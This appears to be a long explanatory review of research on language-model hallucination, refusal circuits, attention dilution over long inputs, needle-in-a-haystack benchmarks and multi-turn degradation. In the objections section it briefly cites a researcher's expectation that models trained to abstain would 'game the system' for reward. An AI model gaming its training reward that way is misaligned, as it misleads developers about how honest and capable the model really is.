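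They checked ten influential benchmarks, including tests of programming, mathematics and graduate-level science, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with invented facts could earn 5 or 6.

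### What OpenAI's own models did

OpenAI illustrated the problem using the results of two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered | Score per 100 questions, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |
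| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini above the newer model, although o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. If each error were penalized by one point, the newer model would score far higher than o4-mini. Its score would still be below zero, so it would have done slightly better by declining every question.

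A rerun in the 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues gives some indication of how often the newer model was right to abstain, which the comparison doesn't show. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so most of its abstentions had been well judged.

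The researchers also tested whether grading could discourage developers from adopting a remedy that works. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who cared about accuracy, the usual headline score, would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less surprising because the researchers changed the method for that case, so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

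These experiments show that the usual grading favours guessing, but it is harder to show that grading is why chatbots guess. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations contribute indirectly, when developers use the scores to choose data and training methods. The SimpleQA comparison is also evidence against a strong version of this claim. OpenAI trained a model that declined half the questions while leaderboards still gave no credit for declining, so the incentive was evidently not decisive.

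### The familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), a smaller relative of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the model declines factual questions by default. When a question contains a familiar name, internal features that represent known people and things suppress the refusal. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name.

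A model can make things up when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact the user wants. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* discusses an example. When the Anthropic team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that other people had written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer.

To find such mechanisms, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that imitates part of Claude with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then diagrammed how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. The imitation is imperfect, so the diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by changing features in Claude itself and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

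In their introductory example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. They tested the refusal in a similar way. When they activated the features for known answers during the question about Michael Batkin, Claude stopped declining and said he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Claude invented an answer to the same question once the researchers had switched off the refusal.

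The study covers one model and doesn't estimate what share of Claude's fabrications come from this misfire. The researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as "existence proofs".

According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and confirmed them by intervention, though only in English. The post extends the work to Arabic, in which Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The intervention still worked on this wrong answer. Such a circuit can apparently register that a name is familiar without checking whether the stored fact is true.

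The features behind a refusal can also respond to things other than missing knowledge. In a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, Anthropic researchers report that role-playing a preschool child strengthened a Claude model's "I don't know" features, although the model could normally answer the question.

The circuit is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' theory. A model trained only to continue text has no obvious reason to decline by default, so the refusal probably comes from post-training. A familiar name turns the refusal off, but familiarity is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a particular question about that person. Better grading might lead developers to train models to use a better guide, but nobody has shown this for the Haiku circuit.

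### Objections and replies

Much of the published criticism is about the proposed remedy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* observes that the central idea isn't new. The researchers agree that the scoring method isn't new. Exams have used negative marking for decades, and the Nature version of their paper cites a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. Their own proposal is to state the penalty in the question and to change the main benchmarks instead of adding another specialist test.

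Hao Peng of the University of Illinois doubts that models would respond honestly. He expects that even models trained to say "I don't know" would "game the system" for the reward, according to the New Mexico public broadcaster KRWG (2026), which cited a news story in the journal Science. Kalai and colleagues don't answer Peng by name, but their rule does lower a model's average score when it abstains needlessly. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model that is 80% sure loses an average of 0.2 points each time it declines to answer.

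That only helps if the model can judge its own confidence, and the Nature experiments suggest that models do this poorly. With penalties of 3 and 9 for an error, all four large models scored below zero unless they used the method of answering twice. They were told the penalty and still answered too often, which the researchers call strong overconfidence.

Another objection comes from a critic in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, who predicts that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. Velldal, another researcher in the article, partly disagrees and would prefer a model that admits ignorance, as long as it doesn't become too cautious to be useful. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, which would be a lot for a commercial product, but everyday questions may be much easier.

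The Nature version concedes that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so questions that state no penalty are closer to real use. A model that can follow an explicit threshold still has to choose one when the user gives none. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

Researchers also disagree about whether fabrication is inevitable. OpenAI argues that it isn't, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Other theorists, whom Kalai and colleagues cite, have proved that for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. These results are compatible, because a model can avoid falsehoods by declining often enough, at the expense of some correct answers.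 In practice, the disagreement is about how much of that loss users would accept.

### How far the theory reaches into long tasks

The theory fits closed-book questions best, meaning factual questions that a model must answer without documents or search. The fact may be missing from the training text, and the usual grading encourages a guess. The grading argument also fits the developer's complaint that GPT-4 Turbo made up values that users had never supplied, because a test that counts only right answers gives no credit for asking the user for them.

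When a model misreports a text in its context window, it already has the correct information. For example, the school renovation plan may give the cost of a new roof while the model's summary gives a different figure. The singleton rate has no bearing on such an error. The main inequality still holds, because it allows any prompt and any definition of error, but here it shows only that a model that can't tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones will write some unfaithful ones. It doesn't explain why the model can't tell them apart or predict whether a longer plan would make the problem worse.

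According to the theory, search can remove one cause of error by supplying a missing fact, but it can't stop the model from using that fact incorrectly. If the search finds nothing reliable, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

The researchers' proof applies less directly to loss of coherence, because it treats a prompt and its response as a single pair. It can count a recommendation that breaks the user's spending limit as an error, but it can't explain why a model would stay within the limit in one reply and exceed it several exchanges later. The researchers also leave out errors that depend on information outside the prompt. From the user's point of view, these include errors that occur because the app has silently dropped the instructions from the chat.

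The Haiku study has a similar gap. A model of this type has components that process each token and *attention* components that move information between positions in the text. Lindsey and colleagues replaced only the token-processing components with interpretable features and took the attention patterns as given. If a model fails to attend to an earlier instruction, those patterns are probably at least part of the cause, and the study's diagrams don't explain them.

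Length matters in Kalai and colleagues' theory mainly because they count an open-ended response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. If every report makes 100 claims, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 63% of reports will contain at least one falsehood even though about 99% of the claims are true. This definition treats a report with one wrong date the same as one that is mostly invented, and the researchers acknowledge that measuring the degree of error would be more natural. Assuming independence is also optimistic for long tasks, where a model may build on its earlier mistakes.

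## Experiments on long inputs and long outputs

When ChatGPT ignores a user's spending limit, the user usually can't tell whether the limit was still in the context window. Researchers can tell because they write the whole input and send it directly to the model. Their experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 show that a model can fail to use a fact well inside its window, and that this tends to happen more often as the input grows. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, is probably part of the reason.

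### How attention works

Models like GPT-4 represent each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, and revise it layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information from one token's vector to another's. A layer contains many attention heads, which all do the same calculation with different learned settings. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the calculation, which has four steps:

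1. The head computes a *query* from the current token's vector, and a *key* and a *value* from the vector of every token up to and including that one.
2. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score. The better a key matches the query, the higher the score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax. A token's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens.
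4. It multiplies each value by its token's weight and adds up the results. The model uses this sum to revise the current token's vector.

If the model were about to recommend a heating system in the school renovation chat, for example, a useful attention head would give a high score to "£40,000" in the user's instructions. This would copy information about the spending limit to the position where the model chooses its next word.

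Since e^score is never zero, every irrelevant token takes a small share of the weight. Suppose the relevant token's score is 8 points higher than all the others, which are equal. Because e^8 is about 2,981, the relevant token gets as much weight as 2,981 irrelevant ones. Among 1,000 tokens, its share is 2,981/(2,981 + 999), or about 75%. In a longer input, the same 8-point lead gives it a much smaller share.

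| Tokens in the input | Weight on the relevant token | Advantage needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 8,000 | 27% | 10.1 |
| 128,000 | 2% | 12.9 |

The last column rises by only about 0.7 points each time the input doubles. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that this growth is logarithmic. A model can therefore keep its attention focused over a very long input if it learns to produce larger differences between scores.

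Veličković and colleagues prove that in any model with a fixed vocabulary and softmax attention, the attention scores have an upper and a lower limit, so every token's weight must eventually shrink towards zero as the input grows. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but its weights spread out as the researchers kept doubling the number of items.

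The proof doesn't give the length at which a commercial model would begin to have trouble. That length depends on the differences between a head's scores, which Veličković and colleagues measured in Google's small Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 points, which lets a head put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token at that length. The widest gap was 14.8 points, enough for a head to put 95% of its weight on a single token among 128,000. The 8-point case above is therefore within the range of a real model, but some heads can concentrate their weight far more.

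Real models have many heads in many layers, which can help offset the spreading because a fact that one head misses may reach the output through another. Developers can also continue training on longer texts. Veličković and colleagues propose dividing the scores by a number below 1 (the "temperature") when a head's weights are too spread out. Dividing by 0.62 would turn the 8-point advantage into 12.9 points and restore the 75% weight among 128,000 tokens. This also magnifies mistakes, because an irrelevant token with the highest score gets more weight too. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a formula that can give low-scoring tokens, such as added filler, a weight of exactly zero. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which methods they used for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

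### Why position matters

The score also depends on where a token is. Without information about position, attention would process "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" in much the same way. One method, ALiBi, subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with the distance between the two tokens. If a head's penalty is 1/256 of a point per token, a fact 2,048 tokens back loses 8 points, which cancels the whole advantage in the example above. Rotary embeddings, which many open models use, instead rotate the query and key by angles that depend on their positions. With this method, scores can become unreliable at distances that were rare in training.

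Early tokens have a different advantage. In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to earlier text, so every later token can draw on the beginning of the input, but few can draw on the last few paragraphs. A fact in the middle has neither this advantage nor that of being close to the question.

### Facts in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how the position of relevant information in the input affects a model's accuracy. For each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system had chosen the other passages for their relevance to the question. They moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list and counted how often the reply contained a correct answer.

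| Place of the correct passage among 20 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| Correct passage only | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the correct passage came first, lower when it came last, and lowest in between. Moving the passage from first to tenth lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. Claude 1.3's curve was much shallower, with about four points between its best and worst positions.

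GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was given no passages. The prompt instructed it to answer from the search results, so when it missed the correct passage, it may have taken an answer from a wrong one instead of using what it had learned in training. Claude 1.3 always did better with the passages, but it also answered fewer questions correctly without them than GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

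An input of twenty passages averaged about 2,950 tokens, less than half the length of the school renovation plan. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window gave almost the same results as the smaller-window version on inputs that fit in both, so the larger window let the model take in more text but didn't help it use that text.

The researchers tried GPT-4 on only 500 of the questions, with 20 passages, because the full set of experiments would have cost more than $6,000. It was more accurate than any other model they tested, but its accuracy also fell when the answer was in one of the middle passages.

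Liu and colleagues' second task used almost no natural language. The model received a list of up to 300 pairs of random character strings and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, whereas the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy in its worst case. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100% on 300 pairs when they put the requested string before the list as well as after it. When a GPT-style model processes a pair, it can use only the text up to that point, so the request must come before the list to be available. The same change made little difference on the questions with Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer takes more than matching strings.

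The cause of the U-shape is less certain. MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve before and after the training that turns a model into a chatbot, which had been a suspected cause because its examples usually start with the instructions. Among the Llama 2 models, the smallest did better only when the relevant information was at the end of the input, and the two larger ones did better when it was at either end.

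### Needle tests of GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens was over 40 times as long as a list of 20 passages. After its release in November 2023, Greg Kamradt tested it by hiding one sentence, known as the needle, in essays by the investor Paul Graham. The sentence recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day. Kamradt asked GPT-4 Turbo what the best thing to do in the city was and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

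*LLM Context Length Testing*, a set of slides on the experiment, describes placing the hidden sentence at 15 positions in inputs of 15 different lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well* reports that recall worsened above 73,000 tokens when the hidden sentence was between 7% and 50% of the way through the text, though the slides give the range as 10% to 50%. GPT-4 Turbo found the hidden sentence at every length when it was at the very start.

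Two other developers reported similar problems. Shawn Wang found that GPT-4 Turbo retrieved information reliably from the beginning of a document but much less reliably after that. Jerry Liu found that GPT-4 Turbo did significantly better than Claude 2 but still had trouble. Liu's test is weaker evidence about attention because, according to LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task*, the document was an Uber annual report of about 290,000 tokens. That was too long for either model's context window, so the software had to split the report and combine the partial answers.

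These tests were all small. Kamradt ran each combination of length and position once, or twice for the longer inputs, and The Decoder warned that the results were not statistically significant. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) ran needle tests on nine models, including a later GPT-4 Turbo, and concluded that the wording of the request also affects recall. The early tests are good evidence that the model could miss a fact in its context window, but not of how often users should expect this to happen.

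### Why simple needle tests flattered models

Later models scored almost perfectly on this kind of test, and companies cited the scores as evidence that their long context windows worked. But the task is unusually easy. A question about the best thing to do in San Francisco repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the needle by matching them. The needle is also the only relevant sentence and is unrelated to the surrounding essays. Someone asking about a renovation plan may need several facts and may not use the plan's wording.

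*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made the needle-in-a-haystack test harder by hiding several needles, some of them decoys, and asking for one or all of them. Other tasks required the model to follow a chain such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and list every variable with that value, or to find the most common words in a long list. The benchmark also included ordinary questions whose answers were in one paragraph among many. Each of the 13 tasks had 500 examples at every input length.

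GPT-4's average score declined moderately as inputs grew, from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 93.2% at 32,000, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000. The version must have been a GPT-4 Turbo, since it had a 128,000-token window. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher average over all the lengths (95.8%, against 91.6% for GPT-4). All 17 models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. Hsieh and colleagues did not test Claude.

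RULER analyzes the errors of Yi-34B, an open model with a 200,000-token window, most closely. In the common-words task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of the model's output was copied from the example in the prompt, which never happened with short inputs. On questions about supplied documents, its accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, approaching the level it reached without the documents. Its answers were sometimes irrelevant and sometimes the same ones it gave without the documents.

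Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked whether their artificial tasks predict performance on real documents. They also reported only one average for each length, so their results don't show whether a needle's position mattered.

RULER's needle questions still repeated the needle's key words. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this overlap. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki to connect the two. Asking which rooms in the renovation plan a wheelchair user can reach could cause the same difficulty if the plan gives only the floors the lift serves.

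GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 29.8%. Modarressi and colleagues also tried questions that did share words with the needle, and accuracy held up far better at long lengths. When they instead put a keyword from the question into an irrelevant sentence, accuracy fell further. Shared wording evidently draws the models' attention to a sentence whether or not it contains the answer.

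One criticism of the test is that it measures outside knowledge as well as the ability to find information in a text. Chroma, a company that later ran its own needle experiments, calculated that 72.4% of the pairs of questions and needles require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is. But GPT-4o answered almost every question correctly when the input was short, so missing knowledge can't explain why it failed on the same questions in a longer text.

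### Effective context length

Both teams reported an *effective context length*, the longest input at which a model still performs acceptably, but they set different thresholds. Hsieh and colleagues required a score of at least 85.6%, the score of the small open model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues required 85% of the model's own score on short inputs, which puts the threshold at 84.4% for GPT-4o and about 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

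| Model | Context window | Test | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (128,000-token version) | 128,000 | RULER | 64,000 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | NoLiMa | 8,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 200,000 | NoLiMa | 4,000 |

The different thresholds don't explain the gap between GPT-4's effective length of 64,000 tokens and GPT-4o's of 8,000. If RULER had required 85% of GPT-4's short-input score, the threshold would have been 82.1%. GPT-4 scored 81.2% at 128,000 tokens, so its effective length would still have been 64,000. Most of the gap probably comes from the tasks rather than the models, since GPT-4o is the newer of the two. A model's effective length depends on the task, and the same model can find a quoted phrase in a document of 60,000 tokens but miss an implication in one of 10,000.

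The threshold matters more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its best score on NoLiMa was only two points above the 85.6% that RULER required, so by that standard its effective length would have been about 1,000 tokens or less. With so small a margin, effective length is a poor measure of how quickly a model gets worse. The fall to 29.8% is better evidence that longer inputs hurt Claude more than GPT-4o on this task.

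The renovation plan is about 6,700 tokens long, which is only 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window. On questions that share no wording with the plan, that would be within GPT-4o's effective length but beyond Claude's. The Cursor user whose attached file and messages came to fewer than 10,000 tokens suspected that the editor was cutting text. The NoLiMa results make it more plausible that Claude received the earlier message and failed to use it, but they can't establish which happened.

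### Holding the difficulty fixed

Questions often get harder as documents get longer. For example, counting the most common words in 100,000 tokens takes more work than in 4,000. In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, using 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept each needle and question the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around them. They first searched that text to check that it didn't already contain an answer, then tested eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Accuracy still fell as the input grew.

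All three work for Chroma, which makes database software that finds relevant passages so that a program can send a model only those. The company benefits if people believe that sending everything works badly. But its staff published their code, and the decline they found agrees with the results of NoLiMa and RULER, whose researchers don't have the same commercial interest.

The researchers wrote eight needles for each question and used other language models to measure how similar in meaning each needle was to the question. On short inputs, the better models could find even the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the ones that closely resembled the question. This extends NoLiMa's comparison by showing that the degree of similarity matters, not only whether the needle and question share any words.

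The researchers also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle was the advice to write every week. One distractor gave advice from a college professor, and another gave a classmate's worst advice. Even one distractor reduced accuracy, four reduced it more, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. A distractor competes with the needle for attention much more strongly than ordinary filler does. If a second token among 1,000 also had the 8-point advantage, the relevant token's share of attention would fall from 75% to 43%.

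Long projects contain many such near matches. A renovation chat may include last year's budget, a rejected quote and an earlier spending limit, any of which could be mistaken for the current figure. When there were distractors, GPT models tended to give confident wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 more often responded that they could find no answer.

In a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues asked 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens. Every model did much better when given only the relevant excerpts, which came to about 300 tokens. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history gave no dates for a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although both dates were there. The comparison doesn't isolate length, because some of the extra text contained distractors, but it is close to what happens when a chat program resends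 a long conversation.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Hong and colleagues found that the needle's position had no notable effect. This might be because their models were two years newer, or because the models had to find a single needle instead of a passage among 20 similar ones. The models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences around the needle. Hong and colleagues have no definite explanation for this, since one might expect the needle to stand out more in a coherent essay.

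In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge and inserted filler between the information and the question. With essays as filler, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percentage points lower than without the filler. When the researchers removed the irrelevant text by replacing the essays with blank spaces, both small models they tested still lost accuracy.

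They conclude that length itself harms performance, apart from any distraction. In one further test, they blocked the small models from attending to the filler, so it took no attention weight, but the information remained far from the question. In another, they moved the information next to the question, but the models could still attend to the blank spaces. Accuracy fell both times. Neither test removed both the competition for attention weight and the distance, so these two causes together might still explain the results without a separate effect of length.

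GPT-4o's performance declined less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, the model lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, 3 on programming and 1 on general knowledge, and it had no trouble adding three numbers from a list of 50. The Claude results are too unclear to use, because the model is called Claude 3.5 in the paper's table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its text, and the table has identical figures for two tasks.

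Du and colleagues also tested a remedy similar to experienced users' habit of moving to a new chat. The model first recites the relevant information, then answers using only that recitation. This raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4 points on RULER's questions. For the small model Mistral 7B, accuracy on mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy works only if the model can find the information, which NoLiMa shows is difficult when the question and the text are worded differently. Newer models also do worse on longer inputs. GPT-5 scored 85.6% at 8,000 tokens and 46.4% at 128,000 in *Oolong* (2025), which tests whether models can combine information from across an input.

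### Accuracy later in a text

A long answer is also a long input, because the model reads everything it has written before it adds the next token. Hong and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no knowledge. They gave models between 25 and 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple", with one different word among them, and asked for an exact copy. All the models became less accurate as the text grew. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place if it came near the beginning.

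In a copying task, GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words when the text was 50 to 250 words long, was most accurate at about 500, and wrote too few beyond that. Its reply limit of 4,096 tokens makes failure certain at 5,000 words, but it first fell short at lengths that fit within the limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the newer Claude models up to its limit of 8,192 tokens. Input and output grew together in this task, so the results can't show whether longer input or longer output was responsible for the errors.

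Factual writing shows a similar decline. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues had chatbots write short biographies, split each one into single claims, such as a birthplace or a job, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported about 58% of the claims by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. Claims later in a biography were wrong more often than earlier ones. Claims about obscure people were also wrong more often, which fits the theory that models make things up when the facts appear rarely in their training text.

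Min and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect of position. The first is that a biography usually starts with a nationality and a profession, which appear in many sources, and reaches less familiar details later. The second is that an early mistake may lead to more, as when a model gives someone the wrong profession and then invents prizes to match. Only the second would mean that writing at length makes a model less accurate. The experiment can't distinguish between them, because it didn't test the same fact at different places in the text. Either way, a reader who checks only the first paragraph of a chatbot's report will probably get too favourable an impression of the rest.

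### Why answers stopped at about 2,000 words

Walters and Wilder asked GPT-4 for 2,000 words in April 2023, and it never reached that length, although its context window had room. In *LongWriter* (2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues asked chat models for articles of up to 30,000 words. The replies rarely went much beyond 2,000 words, even from models that could read 100,000 tokens or more. Output caps don't fully explain this, since even GPT-4 Turbo's cap allowed about 3,000 words.

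The researchers suspected that chatbots' answers are limited in length because developers use few long example answers when turning a predictor into a chatbot. To test this, they trained the open model GLM-4-9B three times, with example answers of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest answers from the resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, close to the length of the longest examples used to train each one.

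To create longer training examples, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan each text and write it one section at a time, with the earlier sections in its input. This produced 6,000 examples of between 2,000 and 32,000 words. After training on them, a 9-billion-parameter model could write more than 10,000 words in a single reply. The earlier limit on length had come from the training examples, not from an inability to produce more text.

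This is strong evidence about GLM-4-9B, because when the researchers changed the training examples, the length of the answers changed too. For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet it is only a likely explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training examples. The experiment also doesn't settle how coherent longer texts are. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the writing for qualities like accuracy and coherence, but they didn't check each claim against a source, as Min and colleagues had, or count contradictions between distant sections.

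## Experiments on tasks spread over many turns or steps

In most of the experiments on long inputs, the model answered one question about one text. But users often explain what they want over several messages, and agents (models run in a loop with tools) take many steps before anyone checks the result. These tasks can go wrong even when the transcript fills only a small part of the context window.

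### One request, revealed in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared how well models did the same tasks when they received the instructions all at once and over several messages. The researchers split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces. One was a school maths problem about Josh, who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made on his home, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in later messages.

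GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instructions per turn and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, such as the repair costs if the tested model had asked about them. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The tested model's best attempt counted, so it had more chances than with complete instructions, where it could answer only once.

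The rewording might have made the tasks harder, so the researchers also ran a control in which the model received all the pieces as a list in one message. They tested 15 models on six tasks and ran each instruction ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of 100.

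| Task | GPT-4o, complete | GPT-4o, list | GPT-4o, split | Claude 3.7, complete | Claude 3.7, list | Claude 3.7, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 | 93.9 | 81.5 | 34.9 |
| Commands to other software | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| School maths | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
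| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 45.6 | 53.3 | 35.1 |
| Summaries with citations | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 | 29.3 | 28.9 | 23.6 |

Across all the models and tasks, splitting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 39% in relative terms. With the list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the fall. The context window didn't overflow either. Most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, and even the summaries needed fewer than 20,000.

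### Good runs and bad runs

The researchers divide the fall into two parts. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores over the ten runs, roughly how well it does in a good run. Its *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the difference between a good run and a bad one. They average both figures over all the instructions.

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in aptitude and unreliability. Suppose one model solves six out of ten instructions in every run and never solves the other four. Its average and aptitude are both 60, and its unreliability is zero. Another model solves nine of the ten instructions, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten. Its average is also about 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

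Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. GPT-4o's score fell from 80 to 66 in a good run and from 59 to 18 in a bad run, so most of the decline came from bad runs.

These measures are coarse for the four tasks that a model can only pass or fail. An instruction scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability whether the model solves it in two runs out of ten or in eight. The success rate can therefore fall a long way without affecting aptitude. The results show that models could still do most of the tasks some of the time, but not that they kept most of their ability in any ordinary sense.

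Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, didn't solve the problem. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points on complete instructions. On split instructions it was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at this setting, and one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

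### Why the conversations went wrong

Models often answered before they had enough information. In the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64.4 when its first attempt came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control when the models answered, and the problems that prompted early answers may have differed from the rest.

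Other evidence suggests the models then relied too heavily on their early answers. Correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions were split across turns than when they were given all at once, perhaps because the models kept parts of earlier attempts. Models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but 8% to documents from each of the second and third turns.

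In an additional test, the simulated user gave models a German document to translate, two sentences at a time. GPT-4o did no worse than when it received the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely makes the earlier translation wrong, whereas a new requirement can change an entire program. Models seem to do worse when they have to revise an answer, rather than because of the number of messages.

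Liu, Zhu and Feng (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the ambiguity of the conversation rather than the ability of the models, and argue that larger models or better training alone can't solve the problem. They add a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, which reduced the loss considerably. Ambiguity explains why a model's first guess about Josh's profit would be wrong, but it explains a wrong final answer less well, because by then the model has all the facts it would have had in the list.

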